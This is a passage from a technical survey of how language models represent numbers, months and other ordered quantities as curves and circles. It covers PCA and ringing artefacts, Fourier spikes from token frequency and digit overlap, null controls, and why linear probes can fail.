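PCA does not bend anything. It rotates the data and drops some of the dimensions, so points on a straight line remain on a straight line in the plot. If an arch appears, the vectors themselves depart from a line. (The MDS map of the House is different, because there the altered distances did the bending.)

In the voting model with 100 bills, each member can be represented by a vector with one entry per bill, where a yes and a no differ by 1. A member at the centre disagrees with each extreme on about 50 bills, so the distance between them is √50 ≈ 7.1. The two extremes disagree on all 100, so they are √100 = 10 apart. If the three points lay on a straight line, the extremes would be 14.1 apart. The points form a right-angled triangle instead, because each bill changes a different entry of the vector. The same happens in a random walk, and in any hidden states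 whose similarity fades with distance in this way.

An arch in a PCA plot can reflect a real bend, but the plot's particular series of waves is evidence only that nearby values have similar vectors.

Language models can get that kind of similarity from the text they are trained on. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months or two years appear near each other in text depends mainly on the time between them. They used only this regularity to derive the waves that word vectors should contain, with the slow waves largest. The predictions matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model.

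Removing the statistics on how often months occur with each other did not stop the months from forming a circle. The proposed explanation is that there are enough other seasonal words to restore the order. For example, "ski" appears more often with December and "beach" with August. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and uses it to explain a spherical arrangement of celestial objects in language models.

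Karkada and colleagues also show that a linear probe can read a position from such waves, because a weighted sum of enough waves approximates a straight line. Very few waves are needed. For evenly spaced numbers, the half-wave cos(πi/N) alone explains 98.6% of the variance in i. A high score for a linear probe therefore isn't evidence against the view that smoothness produced the arch.

### Ripples from squeezing a ring into five dimensions

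Gurnee and colleagues built a toy model to explain the ripples in their curve for character counts. The model starts with a ring of unit vectors in 150 dimensions, each similar to its neighbours and at right angles to vectors further away. They then take the table of similarities between these vectors and keep only its five leading eigenvectors. No five-dimensional arrangement fits the table better by squared error, but five dimensions are too few to match it exactly.

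On a ring, those five eigenvectors are a constant, a cosine and sine that go round once, and a cosine and sine that go round twice. If each vector is similar only to its very nearest neighbours, all five have almost equal weight. The similarity between two vectors an angle φ apart on the ring is then close to

(1 + 2cos φ + 2cos 2φ) / 5

| Angle apart on the ring | Similarity in 150 dimensions | Similarity in five dimensions |
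|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 72° | 0 | 0 |
| 108° | 0 | −0.25 |
| 144° | 0 | 0 |
| 180° | 0 | 0.20 |

The similarity falls below zero and then rises above it again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing, after the signal-processing term for the ripples that appear when a sharp peak loses its high frequencies. In a three-dimensional plot, it looks like a ring that waves up and down.

They got the same result from a simulation without PCA. A hundred points moved on a sphere in six dimensions, each attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve. In three dimensions they settled into a shape like the seam of a baseball, which others have found in representations of colours, dates and years. Ripples therefore seem to arise wherever many ordered points are confined to a few dimensions, whatever the points represent.

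Either the model or the researcher may have reduced the number of dimensions. If the ringing appears only after a PCA projection, the projection may have caused it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues also saw ringing in the cosine similarities between the average hidden states and between the weights of their probes, which suggests that the model itself packs the counts into few dimensions. The share of variance is weaker evidence, because six components explained 95% of the variance in the average vectors, but the first six components of a long random walk explain 91%.

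### Tests that separate a specific curve from mere smoothness

The most direct test uses surrogate data, which are artificial vectors as smooth as the real ones but without any other structure. A simple recipe starts from a random vector and builds the next one by

xᵢ₊₁ = ρxᵢ + √(1 − ρ²) · ξᵢ

where ξᵢ is a fresh random vector of the same typical length. The similarity of two vectors is then about ρ to the power of the gap between them. With ρ = 0.95, it is 0.95 for neighbours, 0.60 for numbers ten apart and 0.08 for numbers fifty apart. The researcher chooses ρ to match the real hidden states, generates perhaps a thousand such datasets, and puts each through exactly the same analysis. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied this process too, and its principal components are again waves. A feature of the real curve counts as evidence of something beyond smoothness only if few of the surrogates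 show it as strongly.

Shuffling the number labels, as the Mantel test does, is a weaker test because it destroys the smoothness along with everything else. The real data will score higher than the shuffled data even if the only structure is that neighbouring numbers have similar vectors. Surrogates can also match the real data too closely. If a researcher copies the measured similarity at every gap, the surrogates will also have any pattern that repeats every ten numbers in the real vectors, and the test can't detect it. The similarity in the surrogates should fall smoothly as the gap between numbers grows.

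The order of the components also helps show whether a curve comes from smoothness alone. For a quantity with two ends, smoothness gives one wave per component, and each wave completes half a cycle more than the previous one and has less variance. A circle with a period of 10 gives two components with that period and similar variance, and they can rank above much slower waves. This difference is less useful for months or weekdays, where smoothness alone gives pairs.

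Measuring distances in the full space can reveal a circle without PCA. In a random walk, the average squared distance between two points grows in proportion to the number of steps between them. A circle with a period of 10 and radius r adds 2r²(1 − cos(2πm/10)) to the squared distance between points m steps apart, which is 4r² at 5 steps and zero at 10. If the circle is large enough, the average squared distance dips at 10, 20 and 30 steps.

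Researchers should repeat these measurements on individual hidden states, because averaging over neighbouring values, for example by sorting counts into bins, itself creates smoothness. This adds to the problems with averaging over sentences and tasks.

A fitted curve can predict a single held-out number merely because it is smooth. For example, if 40 is held out from a random walk over 100 numbers, the midpoint between the vectors for 39 and 41 predicts its vector with an error of only 3% of the variance. It is better to hold out a whole decade, such as 40 to 49, and compare the curve's predictions with plain interpolation between the numbers on either side. A curve with a period of 10 learned from the other decades should predict how the vectors change with the last digit, which interpolation cannot do.

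### Why a period of 100 is more suspect than a period of 10

For the numbers 0 to 99, a random walk has these shares of variance at some of the periods that researchers look for:

| Period | Rank among the components | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (half a cycle) | 1 | 61% |
| 100 | 2 | 15% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.16% |
| 5 | 40 | 0.04% |
| about 2 | 99 | 0.02% |

Smoothness alone would produce a strong wave with a period of 100. A straight number line would too, since a cosine and sine with that period capture most of its variance. The strength of the period-100 component in GPT-J is therefore a weak reason for including it in the helix formula.

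Smoothness produces very little variance at periods of 2, 5 and 10. It also produces almost the same amount at 10 as at neighbouring periods, such as 9.5 and 10.5, so a narrow peak at 10 that rises well above its neighbours must have some other cause. That cause could still lie outside the model's arithmetic, because uneven token frequencies in the training text can produce peaks at the same periods.

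## Curves that come from token frequency, digits and wording

People write round numbers more often than their neighbours, and numbers ten apart end in the same digit. A model could learn either regularity and so show a peak at a period of 10 without representing a quantity.

### Fourier spikes without readable remainders

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, looked for periodic patterns in number embeddings, the vectors that tokens have before the first layer. They used the numbers 0 to 999, each of which is a single token for Llama 3. To measure the power at a period T, they multiplied each number's vector e(n) by cos(2πn/T) and added up the results, then did the same with sin(2πn/T). The power is the sum of the squared lengths of the two summed vectors, divided by 1,000, the number of embeddings. A Fourier spike is a period with much more power than its neighbours.

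Spikes at 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every system examined. The systems included transformers (attention-based models such as GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3), non-transformer models such as Mamba, and classical word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector and have no later layers. The same spikes appeared in the raw counts of how often each number occurs in the training text.

Token counts could produce peaks at several periods. Suppose one entry of the vector is 1 for multiples of ten and 0 for all other numbers. Its Fourier power has equal peaks at periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2, although the entry only separates numbers ending in 0 from the rest.

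Fu and colleagues then trained several models of 230 to 320 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. Three of them were a transformer, a Gated DeltaNet (a recent recurrent network) and an LSTM (an older one). They trained linear probes to read a number's remainder after division by T, and scored them with Cohen's κ, which is

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

A κ of 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. For T = 2, the transformer scored 96% and the Gated DeltaNet 95%. For T = 10, they scored 85% and 78%, which means the transformer's probe got the last digit right about 87% of the time. The LSTM stayed at chance for every T, despite having more power at period 10 than the transformer. The comparison is not quite exact, because the LSTM was trained with a different optimizer (the rule that updates the weights during training). With the LSTM's optimizer, the transformer scored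 72%, still far above chance.

### Why a spike is not enough

Theorem 1 of the paper explains how this can happen. Sort the N numbers into groups by their remainder, and let Φ_T be the total power at T, T/2, T/3 and so on. Then Φ_T/N equals the variance between the groups' average vectors. The theorem has two parts:

- If Φ_T = 0, no linear probe can identify the remainder better than chance.
- For any T, Φ_T can be as large as one likes while the best linear probe stays as close to chance as one likes.

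The first part is slightly too strong. If the numbers 0 to 5 have the values −1, 1, −1, 1, 2 and −2, the values for the even numbers and for the odd numbers both average 0, so Φ₂ = 0. But a threshold at 0 still classifies four of the six numbers correctly as even or odd. The result does hold for probes that rely on differences between the averages, such as least-squares regression.

The second part matters more here. Fu and colleagues prove it with vectors that have a single entry,

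e(n) = Ar + Bm,

where r is the remainder and m counts how many whole multiples of T fit into n. With N = 100 and T = 10, r is the last digit and m is the tens digit. Setting A = 1 gives:

| | B = 0.01 | B = 1 | B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e(8) | 8.00 | 8 | 8 |
| e(17) | 7.01 | 8 | 17 |
| e(97) | 7.09 | 16 | 97 |
| Power at period 10 | 262 | 262 | 262 |
| Power at periods 11.1 and 9.1 | below 0.001 | 3.2 and 2.2 | 321 and 218 |
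| Best accuracy of a linear probe | 100% | 19% | 19% |

With B = 0.01, the numbers form ten tight clusters, one for each last digit, so a linear probe is always right. With B = 1, the value is the sum of the two digits, so 8, 17 and 26 are at the same point. The hundred numbers occupy only 19 points, and numbers at the same point all have different last digits, so a probe can be right about at most one number per point. With a thousand numbers, the best possible accuracy falls to 10.9%. The power at period 10 doesn't depend on B, because the term Bm has the same average for every last digit.

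The published proof uses a B greater than 9, and at B = 10 the points form the plain number line. The power at period 10 is still 262, but it is no longer a peak because the neighbouring periods are about as strong. B = 1 therefore illustrates the LSTM better, since the LSTM had clear spikes.

In the LSTM's embeddings, numbers with the same last digit varied more than 8,000 times as much along some directions as along others, and this variation obscured the differences between last digits. When Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, the ratio fell to about 1,000. The LSTM's κ then rose to 85 for T = 2 and 39 for T = 10.

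### Which part of the text produces what

To find the source of the readable remainders, Fu and colleagues retrained the transformer with altered text or with limits on what each token could see. The spikes stayed nearly the same throughout, but the probe scores did not:

| Change to the training | κ for T = 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
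| At most two numbers can interact | 53.0 |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| No two numbers can interact | 45.0 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Number sequences taken from other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number redrawn at random from the overall frequencies | chance |

In the last row, the numbers keep their frequencies but have no connection with each other or with the words around them. The frequencies alone are enough to produce the spikes, but not to make the remainder readable, and no single ingredient fully accounts for that readability. Taking numbers from other documents preserves the order in which numbers follow each other but breaks their link with the surrounding words. This reduces readability more than any other change except redrawing the numbers at random.

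A researcher who finds a spike at period 10 should compute the same spectrum for the raw token counts and test whether a probe can read each number's remainder after division by 10. A model trained on redrawn numbers is the strongest control for frequency, but few researchers can afford to retrain a large model.

### Last digits and tokenization

A number's remainders when divided by 2, 5 and 10 depend only on its last digit. Fu and colleagues probed eight pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters for these remainders, and κ was at least 98 for all three divisors. This could mean that the models represent the quantity periodically, or only that they represent its digits.

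Remainders after division by 3 and 7 are a better test because they depend on every digit. GPT-2 was at chance on both. Llama-3-8B scored 99.8 for 3 but was at chance for 7, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 98.8 for 3 and 84.4 for 7. The larger models therefore hold information about numbers that can't be derived from the last digit, but these scores are only evidence of what a probe can read.

Numbers that span several tokens need extra care because the last token always contains the last digit. Fu and colleagues also tested numbers up to 999,999, reading a middle-layer hidden state at the last token. The scores for 2, 5 and 10 were again nearly perfect, but the probe could succeed just by identifying that token. The score for 7 was at chance in all the models they tested.

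Tokenization can also determine whether a periodic pattern forms. Fu and colleagues trained models from scratch only on addition. When numbers were long enough to need several three-digit tokens, each output token was a sum modulo 1,000. These models developed clear spikes in their spectra, and remainders for 2, 5 and 10 could be read from them almost perfectly. When every number and sum fitted into one token, the spectra varied with the optimizer and random seed, and the remainders could be read only at near-chance accuracy. On six-digit sums, spikes and readable remainders appeared with a tokenizer that used three-digit chunks, but not with one that used mostly whole-number tokens.

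Training on addition in base 15 made the remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 readable instead. The periods therefore depend on the base in which numbers are written rather than on the quantities.

Researchers should analyse single-token and multi-token numbers separately. If the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, they should compare only numbers of the same length and read the hidden state at the same digit position each time.

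### Numbers that look alike

A model may also place numbers close together because their digits match. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) measures digit similarity with Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. The distance between 100 and 200 is 1, because only the first digit differs.

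In one study, six models rated the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999, a range in which each number is a single token. On average, logarithmic distance explained 61% of the variance in the ratings, Levenshtein distance explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. These shares changed with the wording of the prompt. When the prompt wrapped each number in "str()", which marks it as text in programming, logarithmic distance explained 41% and Levenshtein distance explained 31%. With "int()", which marks a whole number, the shares were 65% and 16%.

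Marjieh and colleagues found a similar mixture inside Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a linear probe to predict the logarithmic distance between two numbers from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The probe's output correlated with that distance at 0.92 and with Levenshtein distance at 0.39. Some of the second correlation is unavoidable, because numbers of similar size often share their leading digits. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) reports the same problem in text-embedding models, where numbers that share digits or token fragments often get more similar vectors than numbers that are close in value.

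Matching digits can produce a periodic pattern even when the representations don't form a circle. Suppose each digit in each place has its own vector, at right angles to all the others. Numbers ten apart then share the vector for their last digit, which is enough to produce a spike at period 10. But each last digit's vector is equally far from the other nine, whereas on a circle it would be closer to some than to others.

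Comparing the distances from 40 to 45 and from 40 to 49 can separate these possibilities. Both numbers differ from 40 by one character, so they are equally far from it if only matching digits count. On a number line 45 is closer, while on a circle with a period of 10, 49 is closer and 45 is 3.2 times as far away in a straight line. Repeating the comparison at 50, 60 and so on shows whether the pattern is general.

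Marjieh and colleagues used the same idea to test behaviour. They told each model that it needed a concentration of, for example, 785 parts per million, and offered it test tubes with 685 and 791. The first shares more digits with the target, but the second is far closer in value. Llama-3.1-8B chose the tube that shared more digits in 37% of cases with three-digit numbers and 47% with five-digit numbers. GPT-4o did so in under 1% of cases at both lengths. Shared digits influence some models much more than others, so a control that one model passes has to be repeated on the next.

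Number length is the simplest form of this confound. Cacioli separated length from size statistically, but a researcher can also hold length constant by using only numbers with the same number of digits. In *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), a model judged whether the sum of two numbers was larger than a third number. When the sum and the third number had the same number of digits, accuracy still fell from 0.93 to 0.62 as they got closer in value, so length couldn't explain the effect of closeness.

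### Sentence and position

If small numbers appear in sentences about children's ages and large ones in sentences about prices, the hidden states will separate by topic, which may look like an ordering by size in a plot. Every value should therefore appear in every sentence template, and probes should be tested on sentences that were not in their training data.

Token position can also produce a curve. A longer number takes up more tokens, which moves everything after it to later positions. The original transformer design marks position by adding a fixed pattern of sines and cosines to each vector, so in a model of that kind, this pattern would produce a curve for a quantity that grows with position. Character counts are especially likely to be affected, because they rise with every token in the line. Researchers can separate position from the quantity by varying them independently, for example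 by adding different amounts of filler text before the sentence. If the curve represents the quantity, the points should still group by value when the position changes.

### What each null comparison excludes

Researchers often can't list every confound, so they also run the whole analysis on data in which the quantity is absent. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used several such comparisons for word categories and grammar. It did not study number curves, but the same controls apply to them.

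One study probed the output vectors of Pythia-160M, one for each token, for 35 categories such as nouns for animals. Median accuracy rose from 0.50 before the model was trained to 0.87 at the end of training. But early in training, a probe that used only superficial facts about each token, such as its frequency and length, could predict some categories well. Accuracy therefore had to be compared with that probe's as well as with chance.

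In a control with matched random tokens, the researcher replaces each number with an unrelated token of similar frequency and length and gives it that number's label. If frequency causes the spike at period 10, the spike will reappear, because the stand-in for 50 is about as common as 50. If the spike vanishes, frequency and length can't explain it. Spelling still could, because the stand-ins don't share digits the way the numbers do.

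Control tokens need to match the number tokens in frequency. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) compares number embeddings across models and finds closer agreement than for a random sample of word fragments. This rules out the possibility that all tokens agree equally well, but frequency could still explain the difference, because random fragments don't have the same pattern of common and rare tokens as numbers.

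One control keeps the tokens the same and shuffles their labels within bins of numbers that have the same length and a similar frequency. Suppose a model encodes only a number's digit count. An analysis of size would still do better with the true labels than with fully shuffled ones, because a full shuffle mixes short numbers with long ones, but it would do no better than with labels shuffled within each length. The bins must be large enough to allow many arrangements, since ten numbers in five bins of two allow only 32.

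He and colleagues used both controls. By step 1,000 of Pythia-160M's 143,000 training steps, all 35 categories scored above the 95th percentile of each control.

**Untrained networks.** A network with random weights shows what the architecture and tokenizer produce before any learning. This comparison is almost uninformative for single-token numbers, because each number starts with an unrelated random vector, so no order can appear. It is more useful for numbers that span several tokens. The hidden states for 137 and 147 can be similar even in an untrained network, because the numbers share two of their three digits. But this comparison can't detect effects of the training text, such as token frequency.

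He and colleagues also fitted probes to lists of the tokens in each prompt, which tests how much a probe can predict from wording alone, and to random numbers, which tests whether a probe can fit arbitrary data. A later section covers control tasks, which test the second possibility further.

The number of shuffles limits how strong the evidence can be. If the true labels are no better than shuffled ones, the true score is equally likely to take any rank among all the scores. With M shuffles, of which b score at least as high as the true labels, the p-value is therefore

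p = (b + 1) / (M + 1).

With 20 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, even if the true labels beat every shuffle by a wide margin. If one shuffle does as well as the true labels, the p-value rises to about 0.095. A researcher who tests 32 layers and divides the usual 5% threshold by 32 needs at least 639 shuffles before any layer can pass.

### Curves derived from word co-occurrence

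None of these controls removes the regularities in how words are used together. Karkada and colleagues derived the curves for months and years from such regularities (see the previous section). They started from a table that compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. Classical word embeddings approximate the leading eigenvectors of this table.

For the months, they assume that each contribution to an entry falls exponentially with the time between two months, at a rate set by a constant σ. The entry for January and April adds up the contributions of the nearest April and of those in earlier and later years. The vectors then consist of cosine–sine pairs that go round n times a year, and the variance of each pair is proportional to

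1 / (1 + σ²π²n²).

If σ = 1, the entry for two months half a year apart is about 65% of the value at zero separation. The pair of components that completes one cycle a year then has 3.7 times the variance of the pair that completes two, and 8.3 times that of the pair that completes three. A two-dimensional plot therefore shows a circle, and ripples appear only in additional dimensions.

The theory also explains why the circle remains when the months' co-occurrences with each other are removed. Removing them changes only 144 entries of the table, while the seasonal pattern strengthens with the number of seasonal words in the whole vocabulary. In a control of the kind described above, Karkada and colleagues found that a handful of seasonal words restored the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not.

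This mechanism can't explain the spikes that remain after random redrawing in the study by Fu and colleagues. The table corrects for how common each word is, so if every number is redrawn from the overall frequencies, all numbers have the same entries and the theory predicts no differences between them. The spikes probably arise because common tokens receive more updates during training. Curves can therefore come from at least two properties of text, how often each word occurs and which words occur together.

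### Whether an origin in text counts against a curve

A curve derived from text statistics can still belong to the model, because a model learns all its representations from its training data, including those it demonstrably uses. Karkada and colleagues treat how such geometry arises and how the model's parts use it as separate research programmes. They name counting characters for line breaks as an example of use.

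A weaker form of the objection is correct. Text statistics can explain why a model has a neat circle, so the circle's existence is not good evidence that the model uses it. If training on ordinary text produces the circle 95% of the time whether or not the model uses it, finding the circle does not change the odds of use. Classical word embeddings are the clearest example, because the months form a circle in them even though they have no later layers that could use it.

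It also matters which statistic produced the curve. A spike that comes from token counts reflects how common a number is, which is a reason to doubt that it represents the number at all. A curve that comes from co-occurrence puts the months or years in their true order, and a later layer could use that order to work out which month comes next. Its origin in co-occurrence is therefore no reason to doubt that the curve represents time.

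Sometimes there is evidence that the model's layers also contribute to the curve. "May" is both a month and a common verb, and it has the same input vector in every sentence. Karkada and colleagues found that when the prompt makes clear that the month is meant, the representations of the months become more circular from layer to layer. A fixed vector for each word can't produce this change, so the layers must be using the context to place "May" on the circle. This doesn't establish that the model's answers depend on the circle.

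Fu and colleagues came closer to testing whether models use the curve when they trained two of their models further on addition. The transformer previously trained on ordinary text learned faster than the one trained on text with randomly redrawn numbers. This fits the idea that readable remainders help with arithmetic, but the second model had also missed everything else it could have learned about numbers from ordinary text. To isolate the curve's effect, a researcher has to alter the curve in a trained model and leave the rest unchanged.

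## What follows when a linear probe fails

Before altering a curve inside a model, researchers usually check whether a probe can read the quantity. A linear probe can fail or score perfectly on the same hidden states, depending on what the researcher trains it to predict, so a failure doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of the quantity.

### One circle, four answers

Suppose a model places the numbers 0 to 99 on a circle with a period of 10. The hidden state for the number a has only two coordinates, x = cos(2πa/10) and y = sin(2πa/10), and there is no noise. A researcher applies four linear methods to these coordinates. For the regressions, R² is the share of variance explained.

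| What the probe predicts | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The number, from 0 to 99 | Regression | R² ≈ 0.006 |
| The last digit, as a quantity from 0 to 9 | Regression | R² ≈ 0.63 |
| The last digit, as one of ten classes | Ten-way classifier | 100% correct |
| Even or odd | Two-way classifier | 60% correct at best |

Regression on the number fails because the circle contains nothing about the tens digit, which accounts for 99% of the variance in a.

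Linear regression can only partly predict the last digit from x and y, because a weighted sum of the two can't reproduce the drop from 9 back to 0. The best fit predicts 3.5 for both 0 and 4, and 5.5 for both 5 and 9.

The ten-way classifier computes a weighted sum for each digit k, cos(2πk/10)·x + sin(2πk/10)·y, and picks the digit with the highest sum. The sum for k equals cos(2π(a − k)/10), where a is the correct digit, so it is 1 when k = a and at most 0.81 otherwise.

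Even and odd digits alternate around the circle, and a two-way linear classifier can only divide the circle with one straight line, which puts at most six of the ten digits on the correct side. Yet the ten-way classifier identifies the last digit perfectly, and the last digit determines whether the number is even.

### Why a probe can fail, and how to check

A linear probe may fail because the information is absent. This is unlikely for a number that is a single token, because each token has its own vector and a lookup table could recover any property of the number from it. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) describes a similar case. PatchTST, a forecasting model, first turns every 16 measurements into a vector with a linear map that loses no information. MLP probes for several computed properties, such as volatility, scored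 best right after this step, while linear probes improved only after a later MLP layer. A low linear score at the first step therefore couldn't mean that the information was missing.

Absence is more plausible when the model has to compute the quantity, such as a sum, or when later layers no longer need it. Researchers can compare the probe's accuracy at the position of interest with its accuracy where the information can't be present, such as at a token before the number. If the probe does no better at the position of interest, the result is consistent with absence, but also with every other cause of failure, so researchers have to check those too.

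When a linear probe fails, the model may still represent the quantity on a curve. Researchers can check this with a probe built for that curve. For a circle, they train one regression to predict the cosine of the angle and another to predict the sine, then compute the angle from the two outputs. Without a candidate shape, they can use a small MLP as a general-purpose probe.

The researcher may also have chosen the wrong target. In the circle example, the value is a poor target and the last digit is a good one. Targets worth trying include the quantity's logarithm, each of its digits, its remainders after division by several numbers, and its value relative to something else in the prompt.

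Probing the wrong layer can be just as misleading. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) probed audio-language models for seven speaking styles, such as whispering and laughing. In Chroma-4B, linear probes reached about 85% in the audio encoder, fell to about 58% at the entry to the language backbone, and recovered to about 80% twelve layers later. Probing only the entry layer would have made it look as if the model had lost much of this information, but the recovery suggests that it was still available there in another form or at other positions.

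Researchers should also train a new probe for each layer. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, trained probes on the early layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to predict whether the model would answer correctly. On late layers, the linear probe was wrong 86.1% of the time and an MLP probe 83.4%. Reversing the linear probe's predictions would have made them right 86.1% of the time, so the late layers still contained relevant information. They acknowledge that a shift in the hidden states between layers may explain part of the failure.

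A linear probe can also miss a code because it has too little training data. If each hidden state has 4,096 entries and there are only a few hundred examples, the probe can fit the training labels perfectly and still do badly on new examples. Regularization, a penalty on large weights, reduces this problem, but too strong a penalty pulls every prediction towards the average, so researchers should try several strengths. They should also train on a quarter, a half and all of the data. If the score on new examples is still rising at the full size, the probe might succeed with more data.

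Finally, the score may require more precision than the probe has. If a probe is off by exactly one for every number from 0 to 99, none of its predictions is correct, but its R² is 0.999.

### Reading values, digits and waves

Several of these problems can occur together in number probing. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B 9,000 addition problems, 1,000 for each length from two to ten digits. At every layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number from the hidden state at its last digit. On new addition problems, the predictions correlated strongly with the true logarithms, but at every layer, fewer than half of them were within 1% of the true number.

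These results are compatible because the numbers span nine orders of magnitude. A probe that detected only how many digits a number has could predict the average logarithm for that length and reach an R² of about 0.99. In the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the predictions formed horizontal bands for numbers of the same length. A high R² is therefore weak evidence that the probe reads anything beyond length. Even a probe with an R² of 0.99999 and normally distributed errors would place only about 40% of its predictions within 1% of the true number, so a low share of close predictions is weak evidence against a code for value.

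Zhu and colleagues ran a control that helps rule out length as the full explanation. They trained probes to predict a random number with as many digits as the numbers in the problem. These probes could learn only the random number's length from the hidden states. Probes for the actual numbers had smaller errors, so they must have used more than length.

Zhu and colleagues also tried an MLP probe with 256 hidden units, which did no better than the linear one. They concluded that the code is linear or nearly linear. But the MLP had to predict the same logarithm as the linear probe, so to benefit from a code for separate digits, it would have had to learn to read up to ten digits and combine them.

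One of their own interventions suggested such a code. While Mistral-7B computed 5678 + 1234, they replaced the hidden state at one digit of 5678 with the state at the same position in a run with 9999. Replacing the state at the 7 changed the answer from 6912 to 6932, as if the first number had become 5698. Probes can read the number formed by the digits so far from such states, which here would be 999, but the replacement changed only one digit of the number that the model added.

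Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by exact multiples of 10 or 100. If the model stored a value with a little noise, its wrong answers should instead lie close to the right ones. Levy and Geva therefore trained a separate circular probe for each digit, using 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000, and tested the probes on the other 200. The probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% of the time in Mistral 7B, averaged over layers from the third onwards.

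They repeated this with the numbers written in other bases from 2 to 14. Only base 5 exceeded 16%, reaching 67% and 72%. Numbers have more digits in smaller bases, which creates more chances of an error, so this comparison favours larger bases. But bases 13 and 14, in which these numbers have at most three digits, reached only about 6%, so the advantage of base 10 does not come from having fewer digits to get right.

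Levy and Geva's comparison between digits and whole values is less fair, because the whole-value probe has to be far more precise. They also placed all 2,000 values on one large circle, and the probe identified fewer than 1% of them exactly. Ten digits on a circle are 36° apart, so a probe can be off by up to 18° and still pick the right one. With 2,000 values, it can be off by only 0.09°. If the digit probes' errors are roughly normal and independent, an accuracy of 91% implies a typical error of about 8° per digit. A whole-value probe with errors of that size would be exactly right just under 1% of the time. So this result doesn't show that the models represent values less accurately than digits.

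The intervention is better evidence that the model uses the digit circles. Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B to add 0 to a number and reversed the signs of both coordinates of one digit's circle, which should add 5 to that digit. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A similar edit along a single linear direction gave the intended number in under 1% of cases. Levy and Geva note that the model could also represent the same number in other ways alongside the circles.

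#### A probe made of waves

Input embeddings present a further difficulty, because each number has only one vector. An ordinary classifier can't learn to recognise 42 if the vector for 42 is in the test set. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, solved this by giving every number a code made of waves. Their probe computes a score for each candidate number n,

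score(n) = (W_out s(n)) · (W_in x),

where x is the embedding and s(n) is a fixed list of sines and cosines of n. Training adjusts the matrices W_in and W_out. The prediction is the n with the highest score. Because s(n) follows a formula, the probe has a code for 42 even if it never saw that number in training.

In most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models tested, this probe identified unseen numbers from 0 to 999 with near-perfect accuracy. It consistently did better than probes based on a straight line, a logarithm or binary digits. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and on shuffled embeddings, so it could not fit just any set of vectors.

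Kadlčík and colleagues' result conflicts less with the finding that models encode numbers linearly than they say. They studied input embeddings and counted exact matches, whereas Zhu and colleagues predicted logarithms from hidden states. Their probe also takes only weighted sums of the embedding and then chooses the highest score, just like the ten-way classifier in the circle example. The change was in the set of answers to which the probe compares those sums.

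OLMo 2 32B was an exception. The wave probe did poorly on its embeddings, although the model got 99.95% of additions and 99.63% of subtractions right. The model must therefore have had accurate information about the numbers, in a form that this probe couldn't decode.

#### The same idea in later layers

In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues extended the method from embeddings to hidden states in ordinary text. Their probe assigns one sine wave to each of its internal features and learns each wave's frequency, amplitude and starting point. They tested it on six models with sentences about times, arithmetic, medicine and cooking, using numbers that were not in the training data. Its accuracy was above 90% in most cases. Most results under 80% came from the first and last layers, where the information about a number is spread over many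 more features.

A probe can also fail because of the text it was trained on, even at the right layer and with the right target. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on ordinary text worked on arithmetic prompts too, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts generalised poorly to ordinary text.

The choice of tool changed the conclusion about numbers that span several tokens. At the last token of such a number, the sinusoidal probe recovered the previous token with 99% accuracy, but accuracy dropped sharply for tokens further back. TunedLens, a general-purpose tool that translates hidden states into predicted words, recovered number tokens at most two steps back, and only about half the time.

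Two other results show errors by the probe itself. In a test of multiplication, the probes failed to find the right answer in 26.1% of the cases that the model got right. The model must have represented those answers before it wrote them, so these were false negatives. The probe could also identify every day of the week except Monday and every month except January. When Štefánik and colleagues reversed the lists, it missed Sunday and December instead. The probe missed the first item in either order, which suggests that the error came from how it handles the label zero.

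### Black and white, mine and yours

The best-known case of a wrong target involves the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs and flip each other's. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of legal moves without showing it a board. They then probed its hidden states for whether each square was black, white or empty.

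Linear probes had error rates above 20% in every layer of the trained model, only a little better than the 27% to 29% on a model with random weights. MLP probes had error rates as low as 1.7% on the trained model but about 26% on the random one. Li and colleagues concluded that any representation of the board had no simple linear form.

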